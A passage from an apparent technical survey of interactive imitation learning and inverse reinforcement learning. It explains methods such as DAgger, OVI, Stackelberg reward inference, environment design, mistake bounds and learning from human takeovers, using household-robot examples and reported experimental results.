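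After N labels, STAGGER's shortfall is at most of the order of uT log M / N. Recordings with N labelled steps contain only N/T episodes, so the corresponding bound for cloning is RT log M / N. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee as long as an interactive label costs much less than R/u times as much as a recorded step. If an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and a mistake lowers the total reward by at most 10, that threshold is 100.

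Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,000 steps per episode. On several of the tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, and the benefit was larger on the harder tasks. The demonstrators were trained neural networks, so the experiment does not measure how long a person would take to judge a single state out of context. Li and Zhang acknowledge that correcting a short stretch may take a person less effort than labelling each state in it separately, which would favour an actual handover.

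Li and Zhang also found a case in which watching first and interacting later works far better than either alone. In their example, a path runs along a cliff edge, where a wrong step is fatal, but sometimes leads onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads only to a rest area. The demonstrator never enters the rest area, so her recordings don't show a clone how to leave it. A beginner that learns only by interaction keeps falling off the cliff before it can explore the rest. With S states and T steps, a clone can still perform far worse than the demonstrator after about S recorded episodes, and so can STAGGER after about ST labels. Roughly S/T recorded episodes followed by a few labels are enough to match her. These numbers come from a task designed to show this advantage, but the reasoning supports DAgger's practice of starting with a high h.

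### Learners that cannot copy the demonstrator

Most of these proofs assume that the learner could represent the demonstrator's policy exactly if it had enough data. When that assumption is false, as it often is, interaction can help for a different reason. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but she can correct any mistake at the second step. A learner trained by behavior cloning has to learn the whole pattern, while one trained with DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction.

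Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalized this result in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* They assume only that the learner has a list of candidate value functions that includes the demonstrator's Q. Their algorithm, OVI, trains the learner one time step at a time. The learner runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps and asks the demonstrator for her action in the states it reaches. It then finds the candidate that rates her actions furthest above the learner's, shifts its policy towards the actions that this candidate rates highly, and repeats. The number of labels it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Without interaction, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of states, even if the list contains just two candidates.

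In four simulated control tasks, the demonstrator was a network with 64 units in each layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. DAgger and cloning did well at full size but got worse as the learner shrank, whereas OVI still did well at the smallest size. In another test, OVI eventually earned as much reward as the demonstrator, although its behaviour remained as different from the demonstrator's as it was at the start. OVI uses candidate value functions to find weaknesses in its own policy, but it does not infer what the demonstrator values, and its guarantee does not require the value function it picks to be the demonstrator's.

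Viano and colleagues also prove that knowing the reward function exactly, and so knowing what the demonstrator values, is not enough for efficient imitation. In a two-step task, a learner that knows which states are rewarding but not which actions lead to them may need a number of interactive episodes proportional to the number of states.

This kind of interaction is now used in distilling language models, where a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. In the on-policy version, the smaller model writes the text, and the larger one provides the continuation it would have given at each point, much as in DAgger with h = 0. The smaller model usually can't represent the larger one's policy exactly, so the results of Viano and colleagues give a reason to expect interaction to help. Because the demonstrator is a program, labeling takes computing time, but nobody has to sit through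 the learner's mistakes.

### From labels to rewards

All of these theorems concern policies. Ross and colleagues' bound, for example, applies to any cost function with values between 0 and 1, because a learner that does what the demonstrator would do loses little under any cost function that makes mistakes recoverable. The learner can therefore meet the guarantee without knowing the demonstrator's reward function.

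The same labels can also be evidence about rewards, if the learner has a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Ross and colleagues suggested a step in this direction as future work, having DAgger learn a cost function for a planner instead of a direct rule for acting. None of the comparisons above measures how many bits such labels provide or how far they shrink the feasible set.

Even if the demonstrator labelled every state, the learner would know her complete policy in only one environment, and the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues identified would remain. Handing control back in new states can fill gaps in the record, but a Boltzmann demonstrator would eventually fill them by herself, so for her the gain is mostly in speed. That gain can be large, because the learner could soon visit a state that she enters only once in ten thousand episodes.

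### When the demonstrator knows something the learner cannot see

Interaction has a clearer advantage when the demonstrator acts on information the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* showed how a learner can draw false conclusions by treating its own actions as an expert's. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* examines when this error ruins imitation and when interaction prevents it. Each episode has a hidden context, such as a target speed, that stays fixed throughout and may affect both the rewards and the consequences of actions. The demonstrator knows this context, but the learner has to infer it from what happens.

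The main test has five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. After every pull, the learner gets a noisy signal of whether it chose the right lever. Over 2,000 pulls, the interactive learner matched the demonstrator at every noise level where the signal carried any information. The clone matched her in some settings, but in others it kept pulling whichever lever it had tried first, which was right only one time in five. A slight change in the noise could make it fail where it had succeeded. Cloning worked in more settings when the demonstrator made more mistakes, because her choices are then weaker evidence about the right lever, and a learner that treats its own pulls as hers is misled less.

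The paper proves that this difference can last indefinitely. As episodes get longer, the interactive learner's average shortfall per step depends only on its eventual error multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from a mistake. The corresponding bound for cloning includes all the errors from the start of the episode, and for some tasks the clone never catches up. In simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, giving the clone a history of the last five time steps made it worse, although the history contained clues about the target. DAgger showed no sharp decline with the same history, and given enough time it predicted the demonstrator's actions better than it did without the history.

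In theory, the learner can get this benefit without the demonstrator's labels. Methods that only let it act in the environment and compare its behaviour with recordings of the demonstrator have similar guarantees. The learner must still encounter the consequences of its own actions, and it must not treat those actions as evidence of what she knows.

The learner can't infer the hidden context from the consequences of its actions if that context is the demonstrator's preference itself. Suppose she prefers one of the two drawers in room B on some days and the other on the rest. The learner never observes her reward, so it can't find out which kind of day it is by opening a drawer. If the two kinds of day are equally common, a policy that acts alone will choose the wrong drawer half the time, whether it learned by cloning or through DAgger. The learner needs evidence from her that day, which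 it could get by walking to room B and letting her open the drawer.

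## Changing the situation the person plans for

Walking to room B puts the demonstrator in a new state but doesn't change the effects of her actions there. A learner that shares control can also change what her actions lead to. If she knows how the learner will behave, she plans around it, so she may choose differently in the same state when the learner follows a different policy.

### A hazard on the short path

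Suppose a household robot pushes a trolley of glass jars while its owner walks ahead and chooses the route. The short route runs past the top of the cellar stairs. The detour takes extra effort, which she counts as a loss of 2. If the trolley goes down the stairs, she loses c, which the robot doesn't know. The probability q of this accident on the short route depends on the robot's policy, for example on how fast it pushes. An optimal demonstrator takes the short route when qc is below 2 and the detour when qc is above 2.

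With q = 0 she takes the short route whatever c is, so the robot learns nothing about c, however many trips it records. If she still takes the short route at q = 0.1, c must be below 20. If she takes the detour at q = 0.4, c must be above 5. Together, the two trips give 5 < c < 20. The robot could then keep halving this range, starting with q = 0.16, which splits it at 12.5. After four such trips, the range would be less than 1 wide. Because q can't exceed 1, the robot can't tell apart any costs below 2.

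The owner takes a loss for this information. Compared with a robot that never has accidents, she loses qc on average when she takes the short route and 2 when she takes the detour, so her expected loss on a trip is never more than 2. If c is 12, her expected loss over the first two informative trips is 1.2 + 2 = 3.2. But on the short-route trip, she has a one-in-ten chance of losing the jars.

She also has to know q and plan for it. Suppose c is 12 and the robot raises q to 0.4 while she still believes it is 0.1. She takes the short route, and the robot wrongly concludes that c is below 5.

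A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and c = 12 would take the short route 88% of the time at q = 0, 69% at q = 0.1 and 6% at q = 0.4. The robot can infer β from her choices at q = 0, because the routes then differ only by the known cost of the detour, and then infer c from her choices at q = 0.1. With unlimited data, her choices at two values of q determine c exactly, whereas an optimal demonstrator's choices at two values only narrow c to a range. If the robot didn't know the cost of the detour, it could infer only the ratio of c to that cost.

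### One reward function for every response

In Kleine Büning and colleagues' scheme, the learner announces a policy at the start of each episode and the demonstrator responds to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Both know how the environment works, and they share one reward function over states, which only the demonstrator knows.

Once the learner has announced its policy for episode i, the demonstrator faces an ordinary MDP, to which Ng and Russell's condition for the feasible set applies. After t episodes, r is feasible exactly when

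(Pᵢ − Pᵢ(a))(I − γPᵢ)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a and every episode i from 1 to t.

As before, Pᵢ and Pᵢ(a) are the transition tables for her own policy and for action a, but they are now averaged over what the learner might do in episode i. Each episode only adds inequalities, so the feasible set can shrink or stay the same. An episode that repeats the policy and response of an earlier one leaves the set unchanged.

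How much the set can shrink depends on how much the learner influences the transitions. If the learner's actions have no effect on them, the demonstrator can ignore the learner, and the problem reduces to ordinary IRL. The learner can't infer anything from the demonstrator's actions if those have no effect on the transitions. If r satisfies the inequalities, so does any positive affine transformation of r (r multiplied by a non-negative number, plus a constant), and no learner policy can remove this ambiguity when the demonstrator responds optimally. In the trolley example, the known penalty for the detour sets the scale.

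Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the learner can induce any transition function, there is a single learner policy for which the demonstrator's optimal response is consistent only with positive affine transformations of the true reward function.

A house with three rooms, worth 0, 1 and 3 to the demonstrator, shows how the proof works. In each room she has two buttons. The first takes her to one of the three rooms with equal probability. In the worst room, the second button makes the middle room 30 percentage points more likely than the first button does, the worst room 20 points less likely, and the best room 10 points less likely. In the middle room, the second button shifts the probabilities by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

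Suppose she presses the first button in both rooms. Then neither shift improves her situation, and since the shifts are opposites, both must leave her exactly as well off. The middle room's reward must therefore be one third of the way from the worst room's reward to the best room's. In the best room, the second button makes the worst room more likely and the best less likely, so when she declines it, the learner can tell which of the two is the best. Decision theorists measure preferences in much the same way, by looking for the odds at which someone is indifferent between a gamble and a sure thing.

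But the learner would already have to know the rewards to offer the right odds. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that it can instead test a guess about the rewards by constructing the policy that would be ideal if the guess were right, and find out in one episode whether the guess is correct.

The proof also relies on ties. The demonstrator is exactly indifferent in every state but one, and she must break each tie in the way that helps the learner. If she had pressed the second button in the worst room and the first button in the middle room, the learner would have obtained the same inequality twice and no equality.

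The assumption that the learner can induce any transition function is even harder to satisfy. For example, a robot that unlocks doors cannot make a door lead to a random room. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption "very strong". They point out that the learner can often cooperate perfectly without it, because many wrong reward functions lead to the right behaviour.

### Learning while helping

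Their algorithm for an optimal demonstrator is designed for this easier goal. It considers only reward functions whose values are non-negative and add up to 1, which loses no generality because every reward function has a positive affine transformation of that form. In each episode, the learner announces a policy, observes the demonstrator's complete response and adds the new inequalities to its list. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, to find a reward function that satisfies the whole list. It draws the weights at random, and draws again if the resulting reward function is constant. It then computes the best pair of policies under the chosen reward function and announces its own policy from that pair in the next episode.

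The learner thus acts as if each guess were right, and its regret comes from the wrong ones. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the average regret per episode converges to zero under two conditions. First, the demonstrator responds optimally and chooses at random among equally good responses. Second, whenever a wrong guess would lead the learner to a policy that loses reward, she has an optimal response that would be a mistake if the guess were right. Because she chooses at random, she eventually gives that response, which rules out the guess and every other reward function with the same set of optimal responses. There are finitely many such groups, so eventually the only guesses left are ones that don't lose reward. The proof doesn't show how long this takes.

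The second condition can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose the robot can unlock one of two rooms and guesses that its owner prefers room A, although she prefers B. It unlocks A, and she goes in because nothing else is open, as the robot predicted. If the robot stuck to this guess, it would keep making the same mistake. The random weights help because the robot may next pick a feasible reward function that favours B. Kleine Büning and colleagues found that random weights improved exploration in their experiments.

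Kleine Büning and colleagues ran one of their two sets of tests in Maze-Maker, a 7 × 7 grid of cells with locked doors between them. At each step the learner unlocks two of the four doors around a cart, and the demonstrator tries to move the cart through a door. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the cart to a random neighbouring cell. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, lie in cells that only the demonstrator knows, and each disappears once the cart reaches it. The other set used randomly generated environments with 200 states and four actions for each party. In both sets, they compared the interactive learner with one that saw only the demonstrator's response to a single, randomly chosen policy, which corresponds to passive observation.

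The first test used an optimal demonstrator whose complete policy the learner could see. Averaged over five runs, the interactive learner's regret per episode was well below the passive learner's after only a few episodes. The second test used a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10. The learner didn't know β and saw only the states and actions of each episode, which ended with probability 0.1 at every step. Over ten runs, more episodes in the same environment improved the passive learner's estimate, but episodes under new policies were much more informative.

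This comparison disadvantages the interactive learner because its regret included the reward it lost through wrong guesses, whereas the passive learner was judged only on the policy it computed after watching. But it also disadvantages the passive learner, which had to learn from whatever environment a random policy produced. A single well-chosen environment might have taught it much more, as the three rooms show. Kleine Büning and colleagues conclude that interaction lets a learner infer the reward function more precisely and from fewer samples. The experiments support this for simulated partners who know exactly what the learner will do.

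Planning is also harder for the learner when its partner makes mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 0.5 can collect a reward of 10 straight away or go to a second room, where the learner will give her either 5 or nothing. If the learner announces that it will give her 5, she goes to the second room by mistake 7.6% of the time, and her expected reward is 9.62. If it announces that it will give her nothing, she makes the mistake only 0.7% of the time, and her expected reward is 9.93. The learner therefore does better to announce that it will withhold the 5, even though giving it to her would be better if she were already in the second room. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, with noisy partners, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, so their algorithm for this case is only approximate.

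### Partners with their own aims

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, study a learner that can observe its own rewards but has to infer its partner's. The partner's rewards may agree with the learner's, conflict with them, or partly agree and partly conflict, as when a car and a pedestrian at a crossing both want to avoid a collision but are heading for different places.

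The algorithm solves one problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the reward function that best explains how the partner responds to the learner's current policy. The outer problem is to change that policy so that the learner earns more, taking into account that a new policy will change the partner's behaviour and therefore the inferred reward function. Mao and colleagues prove that, over K rounds, the average squared gradient of the learner's objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, but the policy it reaches may not be the best one, and the reward function it infers may not be the partner's true one.

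In a simulated navigation task with a robot and a human, the learner's total reward was −21.1, close to the −20.2 of a method that knew both reward functions. The algorithm of Kleine Büning and colleagues, which treats the two reward functions as identical, scored −54.2. In a scenario from the video game StarCraft II where the two players did share a reward function, both algorithms scored about 18.9. Assuming a shared reward function therefore hurt performance considerably in the navigation task, where the assumption was false, but not in StarCraft II. These scores measure behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence that the learner inferred its partner's reward function correctly.

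### Tasks that the learner sets

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the learner choose the whole environment and attach a known bonus or penalty to every state, which is more control than any household robot has. The demonstrator then acts optimally for her own rewards plus these bonuses and penalties.

The learner can use a simple environment to find out the demonstrator's rewards. In every state except a reference state, she either stays for good or moves to the reference state, which she can never leave and whose reward counts as 0. If she stays in a state when the learner adds a penalty of 0.5, its reward to her is at least 0.5, and if she leaves, it is at most 0.5. All her rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the learner starts with no bonus or penalty and uses binary search, halving the range of possible rewards after each choice.

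The learner can search for the rewards of all the states at the same time, because one demonstration shows what the demonstrator does from every starting state. To estimate every reward to within ε, the learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), however many states there are. Seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. But each demonstration is a complete policy, which involves about 1,000 choices in an environment with 1,000 states.

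The bonuses also reveal the scale of her rewards, as the detour does in the trolley example. Amin and colleagues note that changing only the environment also works, with a slightly more complicated proof, but leaves the scale unknown. If someone else sets the tasks, the learner may never be able to identify the reward function, and Amin and colleagues instead limit how many serious mistakes it makes.

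### When two environments are enough

A learner does not need to choose tasks freely if the demonstrator is noisily rational. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that she maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random, which gives a model closely related to the Boltzmann model. In an environment with n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. Her choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1). The remaining n numbers are the values of the states, which her behaviour leaves completely open because of potential shaping.

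A second environment can remove the ambiguity in the reward function. In each environment, an action's reward can be written in terms of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which the learner knows, and the values of the states, which it doesn't. The reward is the same in both environments, so Cao and colleagues set the two expressions equal. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. The reward function stays ambiguous if one shaping potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the rewards in exactly the same way.

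Changing the discount factor can be enough to reveal a difference in what people value. The woman who hates the stairs down to the cellar but likes being there behaves exactly like someone with neither feeling when γ is 0.9. Going down gives her a reward of −0.9, each further step in the cellar gives 0.1, and coming up gives 1. If the robot calls her away with probability one half after every step, ending the episode, the effective discount factor falls to 0.45. A trip down and straight back is then worth −0.9 + 0.45 × 1 = −0.45, and longer stays are worth even less. She will tend to avoid the cellar, while someone with neither feeling will still be indifferent.

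The size of the difference between environments matters when data are limited. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities produce large errors in the rewards. In the trolley example with a Boltzmann demonstrator, raising q from 0 to 0.1 lowers the share of short trips from 88% to 69%, a difference that exceeds its standard error after about nine trips at each setting. Raising q to only 0.001 lowers the share by about an eighth of a percentage point, and more than 100,000 trips at each setting would be needed for that difference to exceed its standard error.

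In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to calculate whether two environments differ enough. They arrange the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in a matrix with 2n columns. A noisily rational demonstrator's behaviour identifies the reward function up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is 2n − 1. The calculation doesn't use the demonstrator's choices, so a learner that knows the transition probabilities could check in advance whether two policies it plans to announce would be enough to identify the reward function this way.

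Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions each, and all the pairs passed this test. So did two versions of a 10 × 10 grid that differed only in how often a move went to a random neighbouring cell, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The researchers caution that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and they give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

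No number of environments is enough to infer everything she values if the state includes something her actions can't influence, such as the weather. She may love or hate rain, but a reward that depends only on rain has no effect on her choices.

This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward function consistent with the first two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing the demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward function further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the walker. After four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of wind, more demonstrators gave no further information about the reward function. It was still ambiguous, but it produced the right behaviour under new wind distributions.

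In a model of how firms invest, with productivity as the outside influence, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward function. The inferred reward function still gave the right behaviour when productivity was far more volatile than in either observed environment. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, they could identify the weights exactly.

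Most of these results concern several demonstrators with the same reward function. Rolland and colleagues point out that one demonstrator who adapts to a changing environment would work equally well. A learner that shares control can make those changes itself, so it doesn't have to assume that different people value the same things. But what the demonstrator values must stay the same from one policy to the next. If a faster robot also makes her nervous, for example, the learner will attribute some of her nervousness to the jars.

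### Changing the environment without sharing control

A learner can get this kind of evidence without taking any of the demonstrator's actions for her. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner chooses the environment directly, for instance by moving objects or adding obstacles, and then watches the demonstrator act. In the paper's main illustration, she walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. In a fixed maze she would go to the same goal every time, and the learner would never find the other two. After choosing three mazes one after another and watching her in each, the learner had located all the goals and most of the lava.

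Their learner chooses the environment in which it would expect to lose the most reward if it had to act on its current beliefs. Suppose the robot with the trolley thinks c is equally likely to be 5 or 20. At q = 0.1 the short route is at least as good as the detour for both values of c, and at q = 0.4 the detour is at least as good as the short route for both, so the robot could act without knowing c. At q = 0.16 the short route has an expected cost of 0.8 if c is 5 and 3.2 if c is 20, compared with 2 for the detour. Whichever route the robot picked, it would lose 0.6 in expectation because it doesn't know c. This is the highest expected loss for any q, and an optimal demonstrator's choice at q = 0.16 would show which value of c is correct.

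A criterion based only on uncertainty might instead send the demonstrator to places that would never affect what the learner should do. Once the expected loss is zero in every available environment, the learner can behave optimally in all of them by using the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. In tests on mazes and simulated robots, reward functions learned from chosen environments performed better under unfamiliar dynamics than those from several other methods.

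The owner could therefore push the trolley herself. If her own risk of an accident is 10% and c is 12, the short route costs her 1.2 on average. She would take a detour that costs 1, which shows that c is above 10, and refuse one that costs 2, which shows that c is below 20. The robot could change the length of the detour just by moving some furniture between trips. If the robot is already pushing the trolley, changing speed is less work and can be done on every trip, but the robot then causes the extra accidents itself.

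## Corrections given only when the learner goes wrong

A robot that varies its speed to learn its owner's preferences needs her to accompany it and choose the route. She could instead let the robot do its chores and step in only when she dislikes what it does. The learner then acts by default, and the demonstrator spends her effort on the situations it gets wrong. The learner can use both her actions and the timing of her interventions as evidence, including the times she could have stepped in but didn't.

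### How many mistakes a learner can make

Amin and colleagues also study a version of their problem in which the learner does not choose the tasks. The demonstrator has a reward function θ that stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward R. In their example of a self-driving car, R rewards the car for parking, while θ covers courtesy to other drivers. A car given only R might park neatly but block in the cars next to it.

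In each task, the learner proposes a policy. The demonstrator accepts it if it falls short of an optimal policy by at most a tolerance ε. Otherwise, the learner has made a mistake, and the demonstrator shows it an optimal policy. An adversary may choose the tasks.

Suppose a robot doesn't know how much its owner minds the noise of vacuuming while she is at home. The noise has a reward to her between −1 and 1, and the robot first guesses the midpoint, 0. A clean floor is worth 0.6, so the robot starts vacuuming, and she stops it. The noise must therefore be worth less than −0.6 to her. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the weaker conclusion that the noise is worth less than the robot's guess of 0, which halves the range. The next guess is −0.5, so the robot repeats the mistake if the same task comes up. Its guess then drops to −0.75, and it leaves the floor alone. A learner that kept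 the stronger inequality would avoid the second mistake, but the weaker one is enough for the proof.

With d unknown numbers, the range becomes an ellipsoid, a d-dimensional oval that contains all the remaining candidates. If the learner is inferring a reward for each state, d is the number of states minus one, because one state's reward can be set to 0. The learner acts optimally for the reward function at the centre, c. Let x list the share of discounted time that its policy spends in each state, and let x* do the same for the policy the demonstrator shows it after a mistake. Then

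(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the learner made a mistake, and

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the learner's policy was optimal for c.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The true reward function so lies on one side of a flat cut through the centre, and the learner can discard the other half. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and uses that ellipsoid's centre for the next task.

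Each new ellipsoid is only slightly smaller than the last, with a guaranteed reduction in volume of about 4% when d is 10. The volume can't shrink forever, because the learner discards only candidates that differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one component, so a small region around θ always remains. The learner can therefore make at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is of the order of d² log(d/ε). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570.

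Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, or about 12 with the same numbers. The adversary asks about one component at a time and sets R so that, given what the learner knows, the demonstrator is equally likely to want either of two actions. The learner is wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for that component. This bound also applies to learners that treat the demonstrator's acceptance as evidence.

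### Choosing from a list of candidates

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that depends only on N, the number of candidate reward functions. Each candidate marks every possible answer to a question as correct or incorrect. The learner answers first and then sees one correct answer, but nobody tells it whether its own was correct. Because a question can have many correct answers, the learner's answer may be correct even if it differs from the one shown.

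Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. For each possible answer, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that mark it correct, then gives the answer with the largest total. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, the learner discards the candidates that mark her answer incorrect and doubles the weight of those that mark her answer correct and its own incorrect.

The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so doubling adds no more weight than the learner discards. But the true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it is at least 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the initial total of N, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the surviving candidates could make almost half a million.

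In this scheme the demonstrator answers every question, but the bound still holds if she answers only after mistakes and the weights stay the same in the other rounds. As long as she notices every mistake, she then has to demonstrate at most 19 times, however many questions there are.

The same argument narrows the gap between the two bounds for repeated tasks. Suppose the learner divides the range of each component of θ into steps of ε/2 and treats each combination as a candidate, under which any policy within ε/2 of optimal is acceptable. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, there are 400¹⁰ candidates, and the maximum number of mistakes falls from 1,570 to 86. However, no computer could store a weight for every candidate, whereas the ellipsoid can be stored as just a centre and a shape.

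*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) extends the weighting method to infinite lists of candidates. The number of mistakes then grows with the logarithm of the true candidate's position in the list, so it helps to put the most plausible candidates first.

### Few mistakes with an unknown reward function

After its two mistakes, the vacuuming robot knows that the noise is worth between −1 and −0.5 to its owner. If a clean floor is never worth more than 0.6 again, the robot will make no more mistakes, so it will never find out whether the noise is worth −0.7 or −1. Its owner may be happy with this, but it becomes a problem if the robot later has to decide whether to vacuum a much dirtier floor.

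A long run without corrections is therefore weak evidence that the learner has the right reward function. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with two candidates that share n correct answers. The learner can use up all the shared answers before it has to guess, so its only mistake can come arbitrarily late.

Amin and colleagues prove that the learner's estimate is within ε of the truth in every component once no possible task could lead it into another mistake. A learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't ensure that it reaches this point, so Amin and colleagues also consider an intermediate case in which the environment is fixed but the learner chooses the task reward R.

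The learner sets R to −c, which cancels its estimate and makes every policy look equally good to it. If the demonstrator still finds one policy more than ε worse than another, the estimate must be wrong. The theorem assumes that the learner happens to pick a policy she objects to, although the learner can't know which one. If it picked at random, it would eventually find one.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the available policies differ in where they spend their time. Amin and colleagues measure this with a diversity score. They write the time shares of K policies as the columns of a matrix, subtract the average column from each, and take the d-th largest singular value, which measures the variation in the direction where the columns vary least. After on the order of d² log(d/ε) tasks, the error in each component is at most ε√((K − 1)/2) divided by this score.

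Suppose a house has a kitchen and a cellar, and only the cellar's reward is unknown. One policy never enters the cellar, and the other spends a fifth of its time there. The score is about 0.14, and the error can be as large as 5ε. If the second policy spent all its time in the cellar, the error would be at most ε. If both policies spent the same amount of time there, the score would be zero, and the learner would find out nothing about the cellar's reward. The theorem also holds for a small, varied selection of policies, so the dependence on K is less of a problem than it looks.

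### Taking over where the learner went wrong

A person usually sees only one run of the robot rather than its whole policy, and a good policy can have an unlucky run. Amin and colleagues therefore count the learner's action as a mistake if its Q-value is more than ε below that of the best action in that state.

After spotting a mistake, the demonstrator could show the learner a run of her own from the beginning. But she might never enter the state in which the learner went wrong, so her run could be irrelevant to the mistake. Her run could also earn less reward than the learner's, because the runs in which she spots a mistake are not a random sample. For example, the learner may have gone wrong only after a lucky start.

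So she takes over from the state in which the learner made the mistake. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, she needs to act for 71 steps, after which discounting makes the rest negligible. A single run is a noisy sample of her policy, so the learner averages a batch of corrections before each cut. The bound on the number of mistakes rises to the order of d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples the bound.

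### Copying the takeover

Most robots that learn from takeovers learn a policy, not a reward function. In HG-DAgger, the learner trains only on what the person does while in control. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. A policy trained by behavioural cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle, a DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the small amount of driving limits the result's statistical significance.

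They also used the timing of takeovers to set a threshold for too much uncertainty. The learner was a group of neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the person took over. They set the threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the car collided 12 times as often when it started in a state above the threshold as in one below it.

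A learner that imitates only what the person does after taking over gets no training in how to avoid takeovers. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, prove that such a learner can become good at recovering from mistakes while being arbitrarily bad at avoiding them. Their method also uses the learner's actions before the takeover. It labels the last few as bad and all the earlier ones as good enough, because the person allowed them. The learner then fits a cost function that puts good-enough actions below a threshold and bad ones above it, and gives the person's own actions a lower cost than the alternatives.

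They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn, labelling the last 15 steps before each takeover, or about 3 metres, as bad. A cloned policy still hit things after 1,680 demonstrated steps. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 steps of human control, and the new method needed 311. But the HG-DAgger car weaved jerkily because it had learned mostly from sudden recoveries. Its jerkiness score was 0.022, compared with 0.014 for the new method and 0.011 for the human driver. In simulation, the new method needed the fewest demonstrated steps.

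The fitted cost function separates what the supervisor tolerates from what she doesn't. It gives little information about which of two tolerable routes she would prefer, because she does not correct the car on either.

### Learning only from the timing

A driver who brakes hard just before a crash shows the learner a poor way to drive, but she also shows that something was wrong beforehand. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this second signal. The learner gets a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that minimizes takeovers. The supervisor's own actions go into the data, but the learner doesn't have to copy them.

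The tests of RLIF used a simulated hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The supervisors were programs of varying skill. A supervisor usually took over when its own action was better than the robot's by some margin, according to a separate value function. That value function could be much better than the supervisor's own policy. The scores below are averages over three levels of supervisor skill, where 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

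| Training method | Pen | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 54 | 44 | 65 |
| HG-DAgger | 54 | 37 | 49 |
| RLIF | 78 | 104 | 109 |
| RLIF, takeovers at random times | 35 | 67 | 91 |

HG-DAgger, which copies the takeovers, was on average no better than cloning because two of the three supervisors in each task were poor. With the best supervisors, it beat cloning on all three tasks. RLIF scored 24 to 59 points higher than cloning, and much of that gain depended on when the takeovers came. With the weakest supervisor on the walker task, timing the takeovers randomly reduced RLIF's score from 103 to 19.

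The timing of the corrections was so informative because it came from a value function for the true task. When Luo and colleagues made that function less accurate, the learner did worse. They also had a person supervise a real robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded every time. However, the learned reward still describes when this person steps in, so it matches her values only to the extent that she steps in for the right reasons.

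### Pushing the robot

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) uses such pushes to infer a reward function. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug high above a table, and its owner pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell from that height. A conventional robot gives way and then returns to its original path, so she has to keep pushing.

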